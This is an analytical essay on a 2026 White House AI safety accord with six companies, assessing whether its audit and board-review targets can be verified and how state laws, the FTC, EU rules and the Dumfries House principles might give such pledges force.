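Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is also no date for completing an audit. He adds that the companies owe roadmaps on cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year, and that the task force will deal with them through the Frontier Model Forum. Neither CNA nor LaCasse mentions these points. Faisal also wrongly applies "will aim" to all the targets, so his other details need confirmation.

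### The targets and the checklist

The table compares the five dated promises with the seven parts of a verifiable milestone, using the wording that CNA quotes.

| Part | Internal team | External auditor | Process for controls | Minimum standards | Board review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | The team exists | The company has hired one | The company has announced it | Standards are "in place" | A committee has met and reviewed compliance |
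| Baseline | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scope | "Model safety" | "Model safety" | "Critical areas" | Internal controls | The whole accord |
| Date | 31 December | 31 December | 31 December | 31 January | 31 January, as an aim |
| Data source | None named | None named | The announcement | None named | None named |
| Checker | None named | None named | None needed for the announcement | None named | None named |
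| Consequence | None named | None named | None named | None named | None named |

The accord's dates are clear, an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023. Most other details are missing or vague. For example, one company could interpret "critical areas" as two kinds of risk and another as ten.

A baseline matters even when the target is an action instead of a percentage, because the companies did not start from nothing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. Such a company could meet the first target by renaming its existing team. Some developers also already work with outside evaluators, and the accord accepts an evaluator in place of an auditor. All six companies might therefore meet every December target without doing much beyond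 what they would have done anyway.

If the companies name their auditors, a journalist can call the auditors to confirm they were hired. Anyone can read an announced process and check whether it defines the critical areas. But an outsider cannot tell from an auditor's name which models the auditor tested, which records the company withheld, what the auditor found, or whether anyone fixed the problems.

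Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee. Directors can be independent of managers and still answer to the shareholders who elect them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of the votes, so an independent committee there is a useful check on staff but a weaker one on him.

The join-or-deliver model can show how much this matters. Outsiders learn of a failure only if the auditor finds it and the finding then becomes public. Suppose the auditor has an 80 percent chance of finding a failure, but there is only a 10 percent chance that outsiders hear of it:

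q = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

With a loss of 20, the company expects to lose 1.6 by doing nothing. A perfect auditor would raise this only to 2. If the current auditor instead published its findings and outsiders had a 90 percent chance of noticing them, q would be 0.72 and the expected loss 14.4. Publication would therefore raise the expected loss far more than a better auditor would.

This understates the value of a private audit, which could frighten a board into acting even if the public never hears about it. Directors who have read about a serious fault can no longer say they did not know of it, and a court or investigator might later obtain the report.

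### One target rewritten

The promise to hire an auditor would be verifiable if a company stated it like this invented example:

"By 31 December 2026 we will publish our auditor's name and a list of the records it may see. The audit will test every control in our safety framework as it stood on 29 September 2026, on every model the framework covers, including those we use only internally. By 30 June 2027 the auditor will publish, without needing our approval, how many of these controls worked, how many serious faults it found and how many we have fixed. If it has not published this by then, we will release no new frontier model until it does."

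The framework's September text is the baseline, so the company can't quietly shorten its list of controls before the audit. The data come from the records and the auditor's report, and the auditor does the checking. The consequence depends on the company restraining itself, as Anthropic's old pledge to pause did, but outsiders can at least see whether a new model goes on sale.

The example calls only for numbers because a company might object that publishing the faults themselves would help attackers. The numbers could still mislead, because a thorough auditor will find more faults than a lazy one. Readers would learn more from the share of faults the company had fixed than from the total.

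The company would still choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. According to Crowell & Moring, laws signed in California in October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors. This process may keep out the least competent or least independent firms, but it does not change who pays the auditor.

### What an auditor needs to see

Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing depends on auditors having secure access to a company's private information. For the accord's first layer, this would probably include the logs of training and test runs, because auditors can learn little from a finished model about what earlier versions did. They would also need to read the company's own incident reports and speak privately with the engineers who wrote them.

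The published wording of the accord's targets doesn't guarantee any of this. A short visit by an auditor who relies on the company's documents would satisfy it. Brundage and colleagues would give such an audit their lowest level of assurance, but demanding the highest would have been unrealistic when companies had four weeks to hire an auditor. The companies could still say which level they are buying and when they expect to reach the next.

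Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a promise that might go further. On 12 September 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can watch events as they happen, whereas an incident such as July's attack on Hugging Face could begin and end between yearly audits.

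An evaluator who works inside a company may still face limits on what they can see or say. An evaluator who can read the training logs but needs permission to publish is useful to the company's managers, and perhaps to its board, but does little to help outsiders verify the pledge. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss at will has a further reason to keep quiet. People who work among a company's staff for years may also come to share its views, which is one reason American bank supervisors rotate the examiners they station inside large banks.

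An outsider could therefore confirm the embedded-evaluator pledge in the same way as the accord's auditor target, by learning who the evaluators are. To judge the pledge's value, the outsider would need to know the terms of the evaluators' access, what they have the right to publish, and when the company can remove them. If Anthropic and OpenAI published these terms, the other four signatories would find it harder to defend a much weaker audit.

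### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December, the day after the White House meeting, the Ditchley Foundation, a charity concerned with transatlantic relations, published another set of promises associated with AI companies. The ten principles came out of talks among industry leaders whom King Charles had brought together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September.

It is not entirely clear what the companies did. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that firms "have agreed" the principles, while The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes guidelines developed with the companies. Helping to draft principles is a weaker commitment than signing them.

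ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) summarises all ten principles, and its summary contains no dates or numbers. Under the principles, for example, AI should serve people and the environment, and be safe, honest and transparent by design. The principle closest to the accord is that companies should rigorously test capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm. To check whether a company had done this, an outsider would first have to decide what counts as rigorous.

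Another, clearer principle is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone medical care or liberty. A reporter might well discover that a hospital or an insurer had left such a decision to a machine. But the hospital or insurer would usually be the developer's customer, and the principle does not specify what the developer should do about a customer's conduct.

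Ditchley says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to judge them as a failed attempt at regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions of value. The principles are closer to aspirational talk, whose worth depends on who takes it up. The Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The principles will have had some effect if negotiators there quote them back at the companies.

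### How laws can give a pledge force

A company can sometimes face a legal penalty for breaking a pledge that has no penalty of its own. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for deceiving consumers. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices.

The FTC would have an easy case against a company that advertised an outside audit without having hired an auditor. Deception would be harder to prove if the company had hired an auditor but shown it almost nothing, because the claim would be literally true. The promise that a company "will aim" to hold a board review would be even harder to challenge, since the FTC would have to show that the company never meant to try. Because the companies made these promises to the government, the FTC would also need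 to show that they misled customers. Even then, a first offence usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four leaders of the AI task force, so he knows what the companies promised. But he may be reluctant to announce that an accord his own administration arranged has failed. State attorneys general enforce similar laws against deception and don't need his agreement. Crowell & Moring observes that these attorneys general, private plaintiffs and several federal bodies are investigating AI developers more aggressively.

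California's SB 53, which allows fines for large developers that violate their own safety frameworks, offers a more direct route to enforcement. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, but protects those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that copied its accord promises into its framework would turn them into duties that California could enforce. Outsiders can check whether any of the six does so. This would be better evidence of commitment than a signature at the White House, because the company could be fined for breaking its promises.

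Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Crowell & Moring single out as the new state law that requires safety audits. The law makes it harder to credit the accord if companies later hire auditors. A company that needs an auditor for Illinois could present the same auditor as proof that it had kept its promise to the White House, and an outsider who counted six new auditors could not tell which of them were hired because of the accord.

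The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI ties a voluntary promise to a law more deliberately. Companies that choose to sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, must show compliance in some other way. The act's duties apply to both groups, and it allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office also receives documents that are not made public.

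Antitrust law can also make a joint pledge riskier. Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Brazil's soy traders and America's largest banks faced similar accusations before they left their pledges. The more precisely the six companies agree on what none of them will do, the more their standards may look like a cartel's, unless a government requires the standards or exempts the companies.

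### Ahead of the law or instead of it

Supporters of voluntary standards can argue that they move quickly. The accord's first deadline falls 93 days after its signing, while Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Crowell & Moring say contains many of the same principles, including outside evaluation. An earlier voluntary scheme was also quick. Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking for a framework under which the government could review advanced models before release, and officials finished it by its 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

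They can also argue that voluntary standards prepare the way for a law. The accord's text says that codifying its measures over time may make sense. If six companies try out audits first, legislators can learn which records an auditor needs and how long the work takes before writing a requirement that would be hard to change. Some of the companies are asking for legislation themselves. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint OpenAI published in June for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws. At the White House, Zuckerberg instead justified the accord by the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine.

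Critics suspect that the companies mainly want to avoid something stricter. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that developers saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". The order Trump signed in June set the time for voluntary reviews at 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico describing this as the industry's latest victory in its effort to avert heavier oversight. The Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, wanted Congress to make the reviews compulsory, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*.

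These reports show what the companies wanted in the spring, before the summer's attacks and the accord. They are also consistent with good faith, since a company may sincerely prefer a voluntary scheme because it thinks a hasty law would work less well. The claim that voluntary standards prepare for legislation is easier to test, because legislators can learn from a standard only if they can read it. The framework for reviewing models failed this test, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The accord's minimum standards could also stay private, since no one has to publish them.

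The accord has evidently not stopped states from making laws. California's new rules on auditors became law in the weeks after the signing, although the legislature had probably passed them before it. The federal government may be a greater threat to state law than the accord. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that the administration ordered its Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and refer them to a Justice Department litigation task force. If that effort succeeded against California and Illinois, the companies' promises would lose most of the legal force they can now get from state law. As the article's title suggests, the administration has so far been late in meeting its own AI deadlines, which gives little reason to expect it to enforce other people's targets.

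The timing gives the companies a reason to show progress. A Democratic-led Congress takes office in January, between the two deadlines, and the task force's 120 days, counted from its meeting on 15 October, end on 12 February, less than two weeks after the second deadline. If fear of a new law drives the companies, they should put most of their effort into steps that politicians can see by then, such as hiring a well-known auditor, and less into slow work on the controls. If they publish their minimum standards on 31 January, Congress can debate them while it drafts a law. Otherwise, the accord may still help to delay a law, but it can do little to help Congress write one.
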